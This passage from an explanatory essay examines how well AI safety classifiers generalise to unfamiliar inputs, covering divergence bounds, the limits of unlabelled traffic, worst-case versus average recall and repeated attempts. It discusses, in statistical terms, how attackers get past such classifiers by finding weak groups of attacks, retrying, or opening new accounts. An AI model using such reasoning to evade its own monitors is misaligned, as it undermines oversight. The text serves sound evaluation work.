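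The bound can be too loose to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues tested it on product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. When they trained on book or DVD reviews, the divergence alone pushed the bound above one half, the error rate of random guessing. They also had to approximate the divergence by training a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of review. This underestimates the divergence, but a valid bound needs a value at least as high as the true one. Still, more distant sources led to larger errors, as the theory suggests.

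Estimating λ is harder because it includes an error rate on the target, which can't be measured without labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to rely on the source. They assumed that λ was small for reviews, since words of praise mean much the same for books and clothes, but that assumption is not safe for an unknown kind of harm.

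*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that training data alone cannot show whether a classifier will work on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 30% of new conversations are of a kind that never occurs in training. In one possible world, all of them are safe, and in another, all are unsafe. The training data and the unlabelled new conversations are identical in both worlds, so the classifier makes the same decisions. Each decision about the unfamiliar conversations is wrong in one of the two worlds, so the error rates from them add up to 30% across the two worlds, and in at least one world the classifier must be wrong on at least 15% of all new conversations.

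Using a more flexible set of classifiers doesn't avoid this. If H includes classifiers that can label the new conversations either way, λ may be zero in both worlds. But two of them can agree on all the training data and disagree on every new conversation of this kind, which makes half the divergence at least 30%. With a less flexible set, the divergence may be smaller, but λ may be large in one of the worlds.

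Evaluators sometimes hope to estimate performance from unlabelled traffic. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that this is impossible without assumptions about what has changed. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% on test data that is half unsafe. In new traffic, it flags 74% of conversations. Two explanations fit:

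| What stayed the same | Share of new traffic that is unsafe | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The share of flagged and of unflagged conversations that are unsafe | 64% | 92% |
| The recall and false positive rate | 90% | 80% |

The classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so only labels or outside knowledge can show which explanation is right.

A weak guarantee doesn't mean that a classifier will fail. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, observe that many models seem to work well on data very different from their training data, even though divergence-based bounds rarely guarantee it. Instead of using divergence, they assume that something about the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same across the two distributions. They work out when source data is enough, when unlabelled target data is also needed and when labelled target data is necessary.

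A safety classifier might depend on the assumption that the features that indicate bad advice from a chatbot also indicate it from an agent. Developers can test this assumption on each kind of harm they know about, but for unforeseen harms they have to rely on it without testing it.

### An average is not a worst case

The error rates in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem are averages over a distribution, and so is recall on a stratum. Attackers search for inputs the classifier misses rather than drawing them at random, and they can reuse any they find.

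Suppose a stratum contains ten equally large groups of attacks. The classifier catches 99% of the attacks in nine groups and 9% in the tenth. Its average recall is 90%, but an attacker who finds the tenth group will succeed 91% of the time.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem even when there is no weak group. If a classifier catches each attempt with probability R, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

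1 − Rᵏ

With a recall of 99% and 100 attempts, this is 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than this.

Averages are still useful for people and AI systems that are not trying to get past the classifier, and many attackers only copy what others have shared. Repeated attempts are also risky for the attacker, because each flag gives the company another chance to close the account. With a recall of 99%, an attacker is very unlikely to make ten attempts without being flagged. This offers less protection if the company acts slowly or the attacker can easily open another account.

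Evaluators can report the lowest recall among the groups as well as the average. A low minimum may be partly due to chance. If ten groups of 50 prompts all have a true recall of 90%, the lowest measured recall will be about 83% on average. Testing the weakest group again on new prompts corrects for this. But even an accurate minimum covers only the groups the evaluator tested, and an attacker may find a weaker one.

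### What the splits can still establish

A low score on unfamiliar inputs shows, without any extrapolation, that the classifier does poorly on at least some of them. Suppose recall is 97% on familiar prompts, but the classifier catches only 40 of 100 prompts from a held-out group. The 95% confidence interval for recall on that group reaches up to about 50%, so the evaluator can conclude that recall falls by at least about 47 points on some unfamiliar inputs. The next new attack may cause a larger or smaller drop.

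Several of the problems above make such a gap an underestimate. If feature collapse puts some new inputs that the classifier handles badly in the familiar stratum, recall on that stratum falls and the gap shrinks. If a held-out group is close to the training data, the classifier will probably do better on it than on a group further away. The evaluator still needs to rule out differences in difficulty before attributing the gap to novelty.

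A low score on one kind of input can refute a claim of robustness. If a developer says that a classifier catches at least 80% of jailbreaks of any kind, catching only 40 out of 100 of one kind is enough to show that the claim is false, whatever the cause of the failure, as long as the labels are right. A high score on that kind would not have proved the claim, because the classifier might fail on another.

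Evaluators can also rank classifiers on the same strata. If two classifiers were equally good, the chance that one would win on all seven independent strata is 2/2⁷, or 1.6%. Such a result is good evidence that the winner is better on inputs like those tested, but the ranking is less certain to hold further from the training data. In the materials study, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had the largest average error of the five models on familiar crystals from one database. Yet it was the best or second-best model on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the three hardest elements to predict.
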